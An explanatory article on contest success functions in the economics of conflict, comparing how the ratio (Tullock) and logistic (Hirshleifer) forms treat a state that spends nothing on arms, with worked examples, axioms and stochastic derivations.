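# Contest success functions in arms races, and what a party that invests nothing keeps

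## What is a contest success function?

A contest success function is a formula that economists use to calculate each rival's chance of winning a contest from what all the rivals spend on it. Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, claim the same territory, and both buy arms because no court can settle the claim. If A spends 30 billion dollars and B spends 20 billion, A is more likely to win, and the function gives the probability. How much each state will choose to spend, and whether it will arm at all, depends heavily on which function the economist picks. Two functions dominate the literature, and they give a state that spends nothing very different chances of winning.

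In a contest, rivals try to win or divide a prize by spending resources that they cannot recover. The prize, V, is here the territory. Effort, x, is what a party invests, which for A and B means arms. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives other examples: legal expenses in a lawsuit, advertising in an election, and the cost of a bid to host the Olympic Games. The loser of a contest does not get its money back, unlike the losing bidders at an ordinary auction, who keep theirs. Effort can also differ from the money spent on it. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, points out that the effort in a war is military capacity on the battlefield, which a state produces from labour and weapons. In the simplest models, however, one unit of effort costs one unit of money.

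The probability that A succeeds is p1, and the probability that B succeeds is p2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set only a few conditions for the function, and a great many formulas meet them. Both probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and a party's chance of success should rise with its own arms and fall with its rival's.

### The ratio form and the logistic form

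The most common choice is the ratio form:

p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m)

With m equal to 1, A's chance is its share of all the money spent, 30 / (30 + 20), or 0.6. Economists also call this the Tullock form, after Gordon Tullock, who introduced it into the study of lobbying. The formula is older, and Jia and colleagues trace a use of it in a model of advertising to 1958. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) describes Tullock's 1980 game, in which two players bid for a political favour and neither gets its bid back. The higher bidder may still lose, because the politician may have other considerations or may judge the bids imperfectly. Tullock was interested in how much lobbyists waste, and his essay *Efficient Rent Seeking* (reprinted in 2008) disputes the common assumption that rivals together spend everything the favour is worth.

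Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set a second formula against Tullock's and complained that economists working on lobbying had ignored it entirely. This is the logistic form:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x2 − x1)))

Here exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Hirshleifer's numerical examples use k = 0.04. At that value, A's lead of 10 gives exp(−0.4), about 0.67, so A's chance is 1 / 1.67, again about 0.6.

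The two answers match only because of the numbers chosen. The ratio form depends on the proportion between the two efforts, while the logistic form depends on the difference between them. If both states double their budgets, to 60 and 40, the ratio form still gives A 0.6, but the logistic form gives it 0.69 because the gap has grown from 10 to 20. If each state instead adds 100 to its original budget, the logistic form still gives A 0.6, but the ratio form gives it 0.52.

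The parameters m and k both measure decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of success. Hirshleifer calls both the "mass effect parameter". Raising m from 1 to 3 lifts A's chance from 0.6 to 0.77, and lowering it to 0.5 cuts the chance to 0.55. Jia and colleagues treat m as a measure of noise: when it is low, luck outweighs effort, and as it approaches zero the contest becomes a lottery in which spending makes no difference. A higher k also makes a lead count for more. At k = 0.1, A's lead of 10 gives it a chance of 0.73. Unlike m, k depends on the unit of measurement, so an analyst who restates the budgets in millions must divide k by a thousand to get the same chances.

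The parameters also determine where an extra unit of effort raises a party's chance of winning the most. If two states have spent equal amounts, one more billion raises a state's chance by about one percentage point under the logistic form with k = 0.04, whether both have spent 20 billion or 200 billion. Under the ratio form with m = 1, it adds about 1.25 points at 20 billion each but only an eighth of a point at 200 billion each. In the logistic form, the return to extra effort rises until a party matches its rival's effort, then falls. In the ratio form with m at or below 1, the return falls from the start. With m above 1, it rises at first, but Hirshleifer shows that it always starts to fall before the party draws level. When m is 3, the return starts to fall once the party's chance reaches one third.

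Both formulas belong to one general family:

p1 = f(x1) / (f(x1) + f(x2))

The function f is never negative and increases with effort; if f is zero for both parties, each gets one half. Setting f(x) = x^m gives the ratio form, and setting f(x) = exp(kx) gives the logistic form after dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(kx1). Corchón interprets f as the impact of a party's effort, so that each party's chance is its share of the total impact. The family extends to any number of parties by adding a term to the denominator for each one. If a third state, C, enters with 10 billion against A's 30 and B's 20, the ratio form with m = 1 gives A one half, B one third and C one sixth.

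All the functions above give equal chances to sides that make equal efforts, which will not suit every case. A defender behind fortifications may do better than an attacker with the same arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas allow for this by weighting each side's f. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the favoured side wins 60 percent of the time when the two are equally armed.

### A chance of everything, or a share

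So far p1 has been a probability, but Hirshleifer also allows it to be read as the share of the prize that the party receives. If p1 is 0.6, the probability reading gives A a 60 percent chance of the whole territory and a 40 percent chance of none of it, while the share reading gives A 60 percent of the territory for certain. The probability reading fits a war fought to the finish, and the share reading fits a partition that the two sides negotiate while taking each other's arms into account.

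A risk-neutral party, which cares only about its average result, is indifferent between a certain 40 percent of the prize and a 40 percent chance of all of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that most people, and probably most states, are not risk-neutral when the stakes are large. A risk-averse party values each additional piece of the prize less than the piece before it, so losing its last piece hurts the most. Suppose the whole territory is worth 100 and B's satisfaction is the square root of what it holds. A certain 40 percent gives B a satisfaction of about 6.3. A 40 percent chance of everything gives it an average of 4 (0.4 times 10), the same as a certain holding of 16. B would therefore give up as much as 24 of its 40 to avoid the gamble.

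The relative difference widens as p shrinks. With the same square-root preferences, a 5 percent chance of the whole territory is worth the same to B as a guaranteed 0.25 percent of it. Which reading applies therefore matters a great deal for a party that has spent little or nothing.

A state that is indifferent to risk may still prefer a share of the prize to a chance of winning all of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the example of a war in which the winner takes all the contested land, but the inhabitants flee to what remains of the loser's country. The winner then has too few workers for its land and the loser has too little land for its workers, so dividing the land would have left both better off on average.

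Laboratory subjects also treat the two readings differently. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) had the same people play both kinds of contest, under rules that should lead a risk-neutral player to spend equally in each. The subjects spent more when p was a chance of the whole prize than when it was a share, and their earnings were lower and more unequal. More risk-averse subjects spent less, so fear of loss does not explain the extra spending. Subjects who valued winning for its own sake spent more.

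### Payoff, best response and equilibrium

A party's payoff is its success times the value of the prize, minus its effort, so A's payoff is p1·V − x1. If both states value the territory at 100 billion and success follows the ratio form with m = 1, efforts of 30 and 20 billion give A a payoff of 60 − 30 = 30 billion and B a payoff of 40 − 20 = 20 billion. The states end up with these amounts if p is a share. If p is a chance, the amounts are averages, and the loser of any one war gets nothing for what it spent.

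A's best response to B is the effort that gives A the highest payoff while B's effort stays fixed. A should keep adding arms as long as each extra billion adds more than a billion's worth of expected territory. Against B's 20, the value of the next billion is 100 × 20 / (x1 + 20)², which falls to one when x1 is about 24.7. A has overspent at 30, because cutting back to 24.7 would raise its payoff from 30 to 30.6, even though its chance of winning would fall from 60 to 55 percent.

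B would then respond to 24.7 by spending almost exactly 25, and the process settles where both states spend 25. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means no party can gain by changing its own effort alone. Hirshleifer calls it a Cournot equilibrium. Corchón explains that it has both names because John Nash generalised in 1950 an idea that Cournot had put forward in 1838. For two equal rivals under the ratio form, each party's equilibrium effort is m·V/4, provided m is no greater than 2.

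In equilibrium, each state has an even chance of winning the territory and a payoff of 25. Both would do better if they agreed to buy no arms and split the territory evenly, which would give each 50. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that such an agreement is hard to reach because no authority stands above the two states to enforce it, and each would be tempted to arm against a disarmed neighbour.

### When the higher effort always wins

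In the ratio form, luck matters less as m grows. If A's effort is 30 and B's is 20, A wins 60 percent of the time when m is 1, 98 percent when m is 10, and 99.97 percent when m is 20. In the limit, the party with the higher effort is certain to win, however small its lead, and equal efforts give each party a one-half chance. The logistic form has the same limit as k grows. Economists call this limiting case the all-pay auction, since the highest bidder takes the prize and everyone pays. Baye and colleagues note that Tullock himself suggested letting the exponent be infinite. Hirshleifer finds the same rule in the combat equations that Lanchester published in 1916, where the larger force, after an adjustment for fighting quality, is sure to win.

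Very decisive contests have no steady equilibrium like the one A and B reached at 25 each. Under the formula m·V/4 with m = 3, each state would spend 75 for an even chance at 100. It would lose 25 on average, so it could do better by spending nothing. In the all-pay auction, if B knew that A would spend 40, B would spend 41 and take everything, and A would then wish it had spent 42. Baye and colleagues show that the equilibrium in such cases is in mixed strategies, meaning that each party picks its effort at random, with probabilities its rival cannot exploit. In the all-pay auction for a prize of 100, each party is equally likely to choose any effort from 0 to 100. Each spends 50 and gains nothing on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize, as the writers Tullock criticised had assumed.

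## What does each form give a party that invests nothing?

If A buys no arms while B keeps arming, A is an abstainer, meaning a party whose effort is zero. Its residual share is whatever chance of winning or share of the territory it still has. Setting x1 = 0 in each formula gives the residual share.

### The ratio form at zero

When A invests nothing, the ratio form becomes 0 / (0 + x2^m), which is zero for any positive x2, whatever the value of m. A loses the whole territory whether B spends 20 billion dollars or 20 dollars. Hirshleifer thought this unreasonable as a general rule. Even a conqueror who meets no resistance has to spend resources finding and extracting the spoils, so a nation that surrenders can reasonably expect to keep something.

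If B spends nothing either, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. By convention, economists then give each side a one-half chance of winning, or 1/n when there are n parties. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find an even split arbitrary when one side has a built-in advantage. They prefer to use each side's weight as its chance of winning, so a defender with a weight of 0.6 has a 60 percent chance when neither side is armed.

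No convention can remove the jump at the point where both states spend nothing. If they disarm together and keep their budgets in the proportion 30 to 20, A's chance stays at 0.6 however small the budgets become. If they keep equal budgets as they disarm, it stays at 0.5. If A has already disarmed and B follows, A's chance stays at 0 until B's last dollar is gone, then jumps to 0.5. When both are unarmed, the first dollar that B spends raises B's chance from 0.5 to 1, which gives each side a strong motive to arm first. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) avoids the difficulty by considering only contests in which at least one party makes an effort.

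### The logistic form at zero

With x1 = 0 the logistic form becomes

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k·x2))

When x2 is also zero, exp(0) is 1, so the formula gives each side a chance of one half without a separate convention. A's chance falls smoothly from one half as B starts to arm. The table uses Hirshleifer's value of k = 0.04, with effort in billions of dollars.

| B's effort | A's residual share, ratio form | A's residual share, logistic form |
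|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (by convention) | 50% |
| 25 | 0 | 26.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 250 | 0 | 0.0045% |

Once B is well armed, every further 17 billion or so that B spends halves A's share, but the share never reaches zero. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) point out in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* that under the logistic form, no party can be certain of winning, however far it outspends the rest.

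Under the logistic form, a party A that invests nothing keeps a positive share, but that share may be too small to be useful. It depends only on the product k·x2, and k can make it almost anything below one half. If B spends 100, A keeps 11.9 percent when k is 0.02 and 0.0045 percent when k is 0.1. Even if we know that a contest is logistic, we can therefore say very little about A's prospects without knowing k.

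Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply to something like an ideal battle, on a uniform battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He expected the difference form to apply where the losing side has refuges, information is imperfect and the winner becomes tired or distracted. Refuges and undiscovered spoils are good reasons for an abstainer to keep a share of the prize. They are weaker reasons for it to have a chance of winning the whole prize, since a state with no army would have to end up with all the territory, including what B's troops already hold. B's exhaustion might bring that about, but it would take more luck. A cautious state would also value a guaranteed share more than an equal percentage chance of the whole prize. With the square-root preferences used earlier, a 26.9 percent chance of the whole prize is worth only as much to A as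 a guaranteed 7.2 percent of it.

### A token effort

Spending nothing is an extreme choice, and A might instead spend a little. If A spends 1 percent of what B spends, the ratio form gives A about 9.1 percent when m is 0.5, 1 percent when m is 1, and 0.0001 percent when m is 3. The next table holds B's effort at 100 and raises A's from zero.

| A's effort | Ratio, m = 0.5 | Ratio, m = 1 | Ratio, m = 3 | Logistic, k = 0.04 |
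|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.0001% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 24.0% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 41.4% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 11.9% |

A's first billion hardly matters under the logistic form, but under the ratio form its value depends on m. Suppose the territory is worth 100 billion dollars. With a low m of 0.5, A's one billion buys an expected 9.1 billion of it, so spending nothing would be an expensive mistake. With a high m of 3, the same billion buys an expected 100,000 dollars, so a token force is almost as useless as none. A would need to spend about 22 percent of B's budget to have even a 1 percent chance of winning.

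Against an armed rival, the ratio form has no sudden jump as A's effort rises from zero. The jump occurs only where both efforts are zero. But when m is below 1, the curve starts off vertical, which gives strange results at very low values of m, where luck should decide almost everything. With m = 0.1, a state that spends 1 percent of its rival's budget has a 39 percent chance of winning, and one that spends a millionth of it has a 20 percent chance, but one that spends nothing has no chance. It is hard to think of a real contest so dominated by luck in which the difference between a millionth and nothing would matter that much.

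In the last two columns, the ratio form with m = 3 and the logistic form give nearly the same result when A spends 50, at 11.1 and 11.9 percent. Two formulas can thus give similar results for armed rivals but differ on whether an unarmed party keeps anything.

### Proportional changes, equal additions and growing budgets

The forms treat zero differently because of a more general difference between them. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms from axioms. *New contest success functions* (2014) calls the two axioms that separate them scale invariance and translation invariance. The ratio form has scale invariance, which means that multiplying every party's effort by the same number leaves everyone's chances unchanged. The logistic form has translation invariance, which means that adding the same amount to every party's effort leaves everyone's chances unchanged.

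Under scale invariance, a party that invests nothing keeps nothing, provided that extra effort always helps a party that does not already have the whole prize. Yu proves this without assuming the ratio formula. Suppose that there are two parties, and that A spends nothing, B spends 20, and A keeps 10 percent. If both budgets double, A still spends nothing and B spends 40. Scale invariance requires A to keep its 10 percent, but B has made a greater effort against an unchanged opponent and should have gained by it. The two conditions are consistent only if B had the whole prize from the start. To cover contests with several active parties, Yu needs one more axiom, which relates the chances in a large contest to those in a smaller one drawn from it. Yu's result fills a gap left by Skaperdas's derivation of the ratio form, which covered only contests in which every party makes some effort.

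Anyone who believes that a party that invests nothing keeps something must therefore give up scale invariance or accept that a rival's extra effort can be worthless. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages explain that scale invariance is attractive because the answer is the same whether an analyst counts soldiers in battalions or in regiments. The logistic form also gives the same answer after a change of units, as long as the analyst adjusts k to match. But when the parties actually acquire more arms, there is no reason to adjust k, so the answer can change.

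Suppose that k stays at 0.04, A continues to invest nothing, and B's real effort doubles each year from 25 to 50, 100 and 200. A's residual share falls from 26.9 percent to 11.9, 1.8 and 0.03 percent, because each doubling squares A's odds (A's chance divided by B's). An analyst could hold the share at 26.9 percent by lowering k each time B's effort rises, but then B's additional arms would not reduce A's share.

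An abstainer does better under the logistic form than under the ratio form only because the ratio form gives it nothing. When the other side spends heavily, an abstainer under the logistic form can do far worse than a party with a tiny fixed budget under the ratio form. If B spends 250, the logistic form leaves an abstainer 0.0045 percent. If A spends 1 against the same 250, the ratio form with m = 1 gives A 0.4 percent, nearly ninety times as much.

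Because of translation invariance, the difference form gives an abstainer facing a rival with 25 the same chance as a state with 1,000 facing a rival with 1,025. The weaker side is 25 behind in both cases, so with k = 0.04 it has a 26.9 percent chance. Most people would expect the second state to be nearly level with its rival, as it is under the ratio form with m = 1, which gives it 49.4 percent. Hirshleifer (2000, quoted by Cubel and Sanchez-Pages) raised a similar difficulty. The difference form treats 1,000 soldiers against 999 like 3 against 2, although any sensible allowance for chance would favour the weaker side more in the larger battle. If an analyst sets k at about 0.405, two soldiers have a 40 percent chance against three, but so do 999 against 1,000, and 900 have practically no chance against 1,000. A value of k that suits small forces thus makes small differences between large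 forces much too decisive. For the same reason, a value fitted to contests between large budgets may be a poor guide to what happens to a party near zero.

*New contest success functions* describes a family of functions that satisfy a mixture of the two invariances, with the ratio and logistic forms as special cases.

### Measuring effort in logarithms

The ratio form turns out to be the logistic form with effort measured on a different scale. Replace each effort in the logistic form by its natural logarithm, ln x, which is the power to which e must rise to give x:

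1 / (1 + exp(k(ln x2 − ln x1))) = 1 / (1 + (x2/x1)^k) = x1^k / (x1^k + x2^k)

The last expression is the ratio form with m = k. The middle step works because the difference between the logarithms of two numbers is the logarithm of their ratio. For the original budgets of 30 and 20, the logarithms are about 3.4 and 3.0. With k = 1, their difference of 0.405 gives A a 0.6 chance of winning, the same as the ratio form with m = 1. Jia and colleagues describe the two forms as equivalent up to a logarithmic transformation.

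On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal proportions, so moving from 1 down to 0.1 covers the same distance as moving from 0.1 to 0.01, and zero is infinitely far below any positive number. A party that invests nothing is therefore infinitely far behind any rival that invests something, and even a logistic function leaves it nothing. On the ordinary scale, it is only 25 behind a rival that invests 25, so a logistic function leaves it something. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages use a difference-form function that is not logistic. When they require it to be scale invariant, effort has to enter as a logarithm, so the impact of effort again falls without limit as effort approaches zero.

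Whether a state that spends nothing loses everything thus depends on the scale on which effort affects the outcome. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, replace money with military capacity in the formula. Suppose success is logistic in capacity. If capacity rises in proportion to spending, success is also logistic in spending, and a state that spends nothing keeps a residual share. If each tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount of capacity, success follows the ratio form in spending, and the same state loses everything. Such diminishing returns may describe large military budgets fairly well, but they cannot hold down to zero spending, where the logarithm implies a capacity of minus infinity. The ratio form's prediction that the state loses everything relies on this least believable part of the logarithmic scale.

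The result also depends on what counts as zero investment. A state that buys no weapons this year may still own last year's. If A has an old stock worth 5 and B has arms worth 45, the ratio form with m = 1 gives A 10 percent if the analyst counts stocks, and nothing if the analyst counts only A's new purchases. Under the logistic form, overlooking an equal stock on both sides would make no difference, because only the difference between the two sides' arms matters. How chance enters the contest also matters. Ewerhart and Sun write in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that noise that adds to effort may be as plausible as noise that multiplies it, depending on the application.

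### Several rivals

When an abstainer faces several rivals, its residual share under the logistic form is

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k·x2) + exp(k·x3) + ...)

with one exponential term for each rival. At k = 0.04, A keeps 26.9 percent against one rival that spends 25, but 15.5 percent against two such rivals and 3.5 percent against ten. Under the ratio form, A gets nothing as soon as any one of them spends anything.

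A's share also depends on how its rivals divide their spending. A keeps 1.8 percent against a single rival that spends 100, 6.3 percent against two that spend 50 each, and 8.4 percent against four that spend 25 each. Dividing the spending helps A at first because the exponential form heavily rewards concentrated effort. Beyond four rivals, the number of claimants begins to outweigh this effect, and against a hundred rivals that spend 1 each, A keeps about 1 percent.

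Under the logistic form, parties that spend nothing also reduce one another's shares. The number 1 in the denominator is A's own term, exp(0), and every further abstainer adds another 1. If B spends 25 and ten other states spend nothing, B's chance of winning is 21.4 percent and each of the ten has 7.9 percent, so one of the unarmed states is far more likely to win than B. Yu's axiom of dummy consistency excludes such results by requiring that the others' chances be the same whether or not an inactive party belongs to the contest. Unlike the logistic form, the ratio form satisfies this axiom. An analyst therefore has to decide which of the many states that spend nothing have a claim to the territory before using the logistic form to work out what an abstainer keeps.

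## Where do the two forms come from?

Bad weather or a general's mistake can let the weaker side win a war, so spending alone does not decide the outcome. Economists can derive a contest success function by specifying how luck combines with spending and then calculating each side's chance of winning. The two forms come from different ways of combining luck and spending, and an unarmed state has a chance of winning under only one of them.

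### Luck that adds to effort

Suppose that each state's performance is its effort plus a random amount θ, which stands for luck and can be negative. The state with the higher performance wins, so A wins if

x1 + θ1 > x2 + θ2

If A has spent nothing, its luck is its whole performance, and it wins whenever that luck exceeds B's by more than x2.

The logistic form follows if luck has an extreme-value distribution, in which θ is at or below any number z with probability exp(−exp(−kz)). Jia and colleagues credit the result to McFadden's work of 1974 on the statistics of individual choice. To derive it for two parties, fix A's luck at z. A then wins if B's luck is below z + x1 − x2, which has probability

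exp(−exp(−k(z + x1 − x2))) = exp(−uR), where u = exp(−kz) and R = exp(k(x2 − x1))

It remains to average over A's luck. Because θ1 is at or below z with probability exp(−u), u is a random positive number with density exp(−u). A's chance is therefore an integral over u from zero to infinity:

p1 = ∫ exp(−u) · exp(−uR) du = 1 / (1 + R) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x2 − x1)))

In this derivation, a higher k means that luck matters less compared with effort. The standard deviation of θ, a state's luck, is about 1.28/k, so with Hirshleifer's k of 0.04 it is about 32 billion dollars' worth of arms. An unarmed A therefore still has a fair chance against a rival that spends 25 billion.

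Other distributions of luck give similar answers for moderate gaps in spending and very different ones for large gaps. If luck follows the normal distribution with the same spread, an unarmed A has a 29 percent chance of winning when B spends 25 and a 1.4 percent chance when B spends 100, close to the logistic form's 26.9 and 1.8 percent. When B spends 250, A's chance is one in 22,000 under the logistic form and one in 57 million under the normal distribution. If luck can never move either side's performance by more than 20, A has no chance once B spends more than 40. With additive luck, therefore, a side that spends nothing can win only if luck can make up for everything its rival has spent.

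### Luck that multiplies effort

Luck might instead work through the forces a state already has. A gap in the enemy's line is worth more to a large army than to a small one, and worth nothing to a state with no troops to send through it. Performance is then effort times luck, with θ always positive, and A wins if

x1·θ1 > x2·θ2

If x1 is zero, the left side is zero however lucky A is.

Hirshleifer and Riley (1992), whose result Jia and colleagues report, derived the ratio form with m = 1 by assuming exponential luck, which exceeds any positive z with probability exp(−z). If A's luck is z, A wins when B's luck is below z·x1/x2. Averaging over z gives

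p1 = ∫ exp(−z) · (1 − exp(−z·x1/x2)) dz = 1 − x2/(x1 + x2) = x1/(x1 + x2)

*A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions* (Jia, 2008) derives the ratio form from a different distribution, the inverse exponential. In its simplest version, θ is at or below z with probability exp(−z^(−m)). The calculation is the same as for the logistic form, except that u is z^(−m) and R is (x2/x1)^m. This gives 1 / (1 + (x2/x1)^m), the ratio form for any m.

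With three or more parties, multiplicative luck produces the ratio form only if it follows the inverse exponential distribution. If A, B and C spend 30, 20 and 10, for example, exponential luck gives A a 53 percent chance of winning, while the ratio form with m = 1 gives it 50 percent. When m is 1, half of all draws from the inverse exponential distribution fall below 1.44, but about one in a hundred exceeds 100. These rare large draws let a state that spends 1 percent as much as its rival win about 1 percent of the time.

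If A spends nothing, it loses whenever B's performance is above zero, however A's luck is distributed. But suppose B's campaign has a 10 percent chance of achieving nothing. In that case both performances are zero, and the usual convention of splitting ties evenly gives A a 5 percent chance of the prize overall. This cannot happen in the ratio form, because its luck is never exactly zero.

Luck can also do both. Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest “additive”?*, asked which rules for combining effort and luck produce a contest that is strategically the same as the additive one after a change of scale. Multiplication qualifies if effort is above zero, because taking logarithms turns it into addition. So does the rule

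performance = x + θ + x·θ

Under this rule, a heavily armed state's performance is close to its effort times (1 + θ), so luck almost entirely acts by multiplying effort. An unarmed state's performance is θ, so it can still win if its luck is good enough. We therefore can't infer much about an unarmed state's chances from how luck affects well-armed rivals.

The same choice arises when a politician awards a prize to one of two lobbyists. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Corchón and Dahm (2010) in which the politician has a private taste, θ, that the lobbyists cannot observe and that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In a simple version, the politician values A's payment at (1 − θ)·x1 and B's at θ·x2. A wins when θ is below x1/(x1 + x2), which gives the ratio form with m = 1. A lobbyist who pays nothing loses even if the politician strongly favours them, because the taste multiplies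 a payment of zero. If the taste were added to the payment instead, that lobbyist could win because the politician liked their proposal.

### Axioms

Skaperdas derived both forms from axioms that include no assumption about luck. *Generalized Contest Success Functions* (Rai and Sarin, 2007) presents these axioms with full proofs. Some only restate the basic conditions on any contest success function or require equal chances for equal efforts. The important ones concern what happens when some contestants leave the contest.

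Suppose A, B and C have chances of winning of one half, one third and one sixth, and we learn that C has not won. A's chance is now 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6. The axiom of consistency requires A to have the same chance in a contest against B alone. Independence of irrelevant alternatives then requires that chance to depend only on what A and B have spent, whether C spent 10 or 1,000. Real wars can violate this axiom. If C's army stands on B's border, B has to keep troops there, and A's odds against B improve.

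Together the two axioms lead to the general family f(x1) / (f(x1) + f(x2)). With the effort of a third party, C, held fixed, f(x) is the chance of winning for a party with effort x, divided by C's chance. The axioms make this ratio the same whoever else is fighting. The chances of A, B and C must then be in the proportion f(x1) : f(x2) : 1, and dropping C leaves the formula for two parties.

Skaperdas then obtained each form by adding one of the two invariances from the previous section. Under scale invariance, doubling both efforts must leave f(x1)/f(x2) unchanged, so doubling must multiply f by the same factor at every level of effort. If that factor is 4, quadrupling effort multiplies f by 16, and f must be proportional to x². Other factors give other powers of x, and these powers produce the ratio form. Doubling zero effort leaves it at zero, so f(0) must equal four times itself and must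 therefore be zero.

Under translation invariance, adding a fixed amount to a party's investment must multiply f by the same factor at every level of investment. If investing ten billion more multiplies f by 1.5, investing twenty billion more multiplies it by 2.25. Only an exponential function grows this way, here with a k of about 0.04. It is positive even at zero, so a party that invests nothing keeps a share.

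The independence assumption rules nothing out when there are only two parties. If A and B are the only states, translation invariance and equal treatment allow many functions of x1 − x2, including the one that normally distributed luck produces. The exact logistic curve for two states therefore depends on an assumption about how they would fare against a third.

In *Success functions in large contests*, Azrieli and Chambers (2024) similarly found that translation invariance does not imply the logistic curve. They studied contests with a very large number of entrants, such as competitions for research grants, in which everyone whose performance exceeds a cutoff wins. They proved that performance is effort plus luck if and only if the chances of winning satisfy four conditions, one of which is translation invariance. Luck can then have any continuous distribution that leaves no range of values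 impossible, not just an extreme-value distribution.

In Azrieli and Chambers's model, people who stay out of the contest win nothing, even though luck adds to entrants' effort. For example, a researcher who does not apply for a grant cannot get one by luck. The logistic form gives abstainers a chance only because it treats them as entrants who spend nothing.

Clark and Riis (1998) merged the consistency and independence axioms into one when they extended Skaperdas's work to parties with different abilities. Rai and Sarin point out that the merged axiom holds only for functions that give a party that makes no effort no chance of winning, so anyone who starts from this axiom has already assumed that such a party loses. The logistic form satisfies the two original axioms but fails the merged one.

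Rai and Sarin also allow each party several kinds of investment, some fixed before the contest begins. If A has mountain defences but buys no arms, it keeps a share when defences and arms add together and loses everything when they multiply. Both rules can satisfy scale invariance if the defences are scaled along with the arms. The axiom therefore rules out a residual share only for a party with no investment of any kind.

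### Races for a discovery

In some contests, more effort means more chances to discover something. Jia and colleagues report that Baye and Hoppe (2003), building on work by Fullerton and McAfee (1999), proved that certain innovation tournaments are equivalent to ratio contests. Each firm in such a tournament pays for experiments. Each experiment produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins a monopoly on the product. If A runs 30 experiments and B runs 20, each of the 50 ideas is equally likely to be the best, so A's chance of winning is 30/50, or 0.6. A firm that runs no experiments has no idea to enter, so it cannot win.

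This is the ratio form with m = 1, but only if every experiment costs the same and draws independently from the same distribution, and efforts are whole numbers. The prize is the value of the best idea, so it grows as the firms run more experiments, though by less each time. If quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of 5 ideas is worth 0.83 on average and the best of 50 is worth 0.98. Baye and Hoppe also found a version with a fixed prize, but it too requires whole numbers of experiments.

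Other values of m arise if the number of experiments is not proportional to effort. Jia and Skaperdas describe an interpretation by Fu and Lu in which each party makes several independent attempts and only its best one counts. If effort x buys x^m attempts, a party's chance of having the best attempt overall follows the ratio form with exponent m. If m is 0.5, for example, a party must quadruple its effort to double its attempts.

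A firm may also have ideas it did not pay for. Giebe and Gürtler consider innovation contests in which each firm gets the best of a + x draws, where a represents its ability and x is the number of draws it buys. If a is 1 for both firms, and B buys 20 draws while A buys none, A has one of the 22 draws and a 4.5 percent chance of winning.

In a patent race, the prize goes to the firm that makes the discovery first. Effort buys a rate of discovery, h, which is the chance per unit of time that a firm succeeds if nobody has succeeded yet. The probability that neither firm has succeeded by time t is exp(−(h1 + h2)t), so A's chance of being first is

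p1 = ∫ h1 · exp(−(h1 + h2)t) dt = h1 / (h1 + h2)

A firm with a rate of zero never succeeds. Setting h = x^m gives the ratio form.

Firms also care about how long a discovery takes. With a discount rate r, the present value of A's expected prize is V·h1 / (h1 + h2 + r), a type of formula that Jia and colleagues trace to Loury (1979). If h1 is 30 percent a year, h2 is 20 percent and r is 5 percent, A can expect 54.5 percent of V and B 36.4 percent, with the remaining 9.1 percent lost to delay.

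Baye and Hoppe's equivalence therefore holds only as r approaches zero. It also requires m to be at most 1 and, with n firms, the prize V to be at most n²/(n − 1). For two firms the limit on V is 4, in units where an effort of 1 produces the highest rate the model allows. With m = 1, each of the two firms has an equilibrium effort of V/4, so a larger prize would push their efforts above 1.

*A Threshold Interpretation of the Ratio-Form Contest Success Function* extends the patent-race result to contests with several rounds and threshold levels of success, and obtains the ratio form as a limit. An example shows why a limit may be necessary. If A has a 3 percent chance of a breakthrough in each round and B has a 2 percent chance, A is first 59.5 percent of the time, B is first 39.3 percent, and they succeed in the same round 1.2 percent. As the rounds become shorter and the chances shrink in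 proportion, ties disappear and A's chance of being first approaches 60 percent.

These races give good reason to accept the ratio form's result at zero when the prize requires a discovery and only effort can produce one. They give weaker reason to apply it to territory, which A already occupies and can keep without discovering anything.

### Hirshleifer's battlefield

Hirshleifer chose the logistic curve because it met two requirements. A party that commits nothing should be able to keep something, and extra effort should have its greatest effect when the two sides are equal. He supported the second requirement with the saying that "God is on the side of the larger battalions". He also cited T. N. Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the return to extra force generally began to fall when the two sides were nearly equal. Dupuy attributed the small departure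 from exact equality to the greater effectiveness of German units.

Many curves meet both requirements. For example, a model with normally distributed luck gives an unarmed state some chance of winning and makes extra effort count most when the two sides are equal. Even the ratio form nearly meets the second requirement when m is high. With m = 10, the return to extra effort peaks when a state reaches 98 percent of its rival's effort. The case for the logistic curve specifically must therefore come from Hirshleifer's battlefield conditions: refuges, poor information and a tired victor.

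A different curve may fit when A has a refuge. If B's army cannot reach a tenth of the territory, A keeps that tenth whether B spends 25 or 250. Under the logistic form with k = 0.04, A's share would shrink almost to nothing as B's spending rose from 25 to 250.

Poor information fits better if it means that B has trouble finding the spoils. Suppose each billion that B spends on searching uncovers about 4 percent of what is still hidden. A then keeps exp(−0.04·x2) of the prize, which is 1.83 percent when B spends 100 billion, close to the logistic form's 1.80 percent. But if B spends nothing, A keeps everything, whereas the logistic form gives A half. The search argument also doesn't cover a contest in which both sides are armed. If poor information instead means that commanders misjudge the size of armies, their errors may well grow in proportion to the armies, which would favour multiplicative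 luck and the ratio form.

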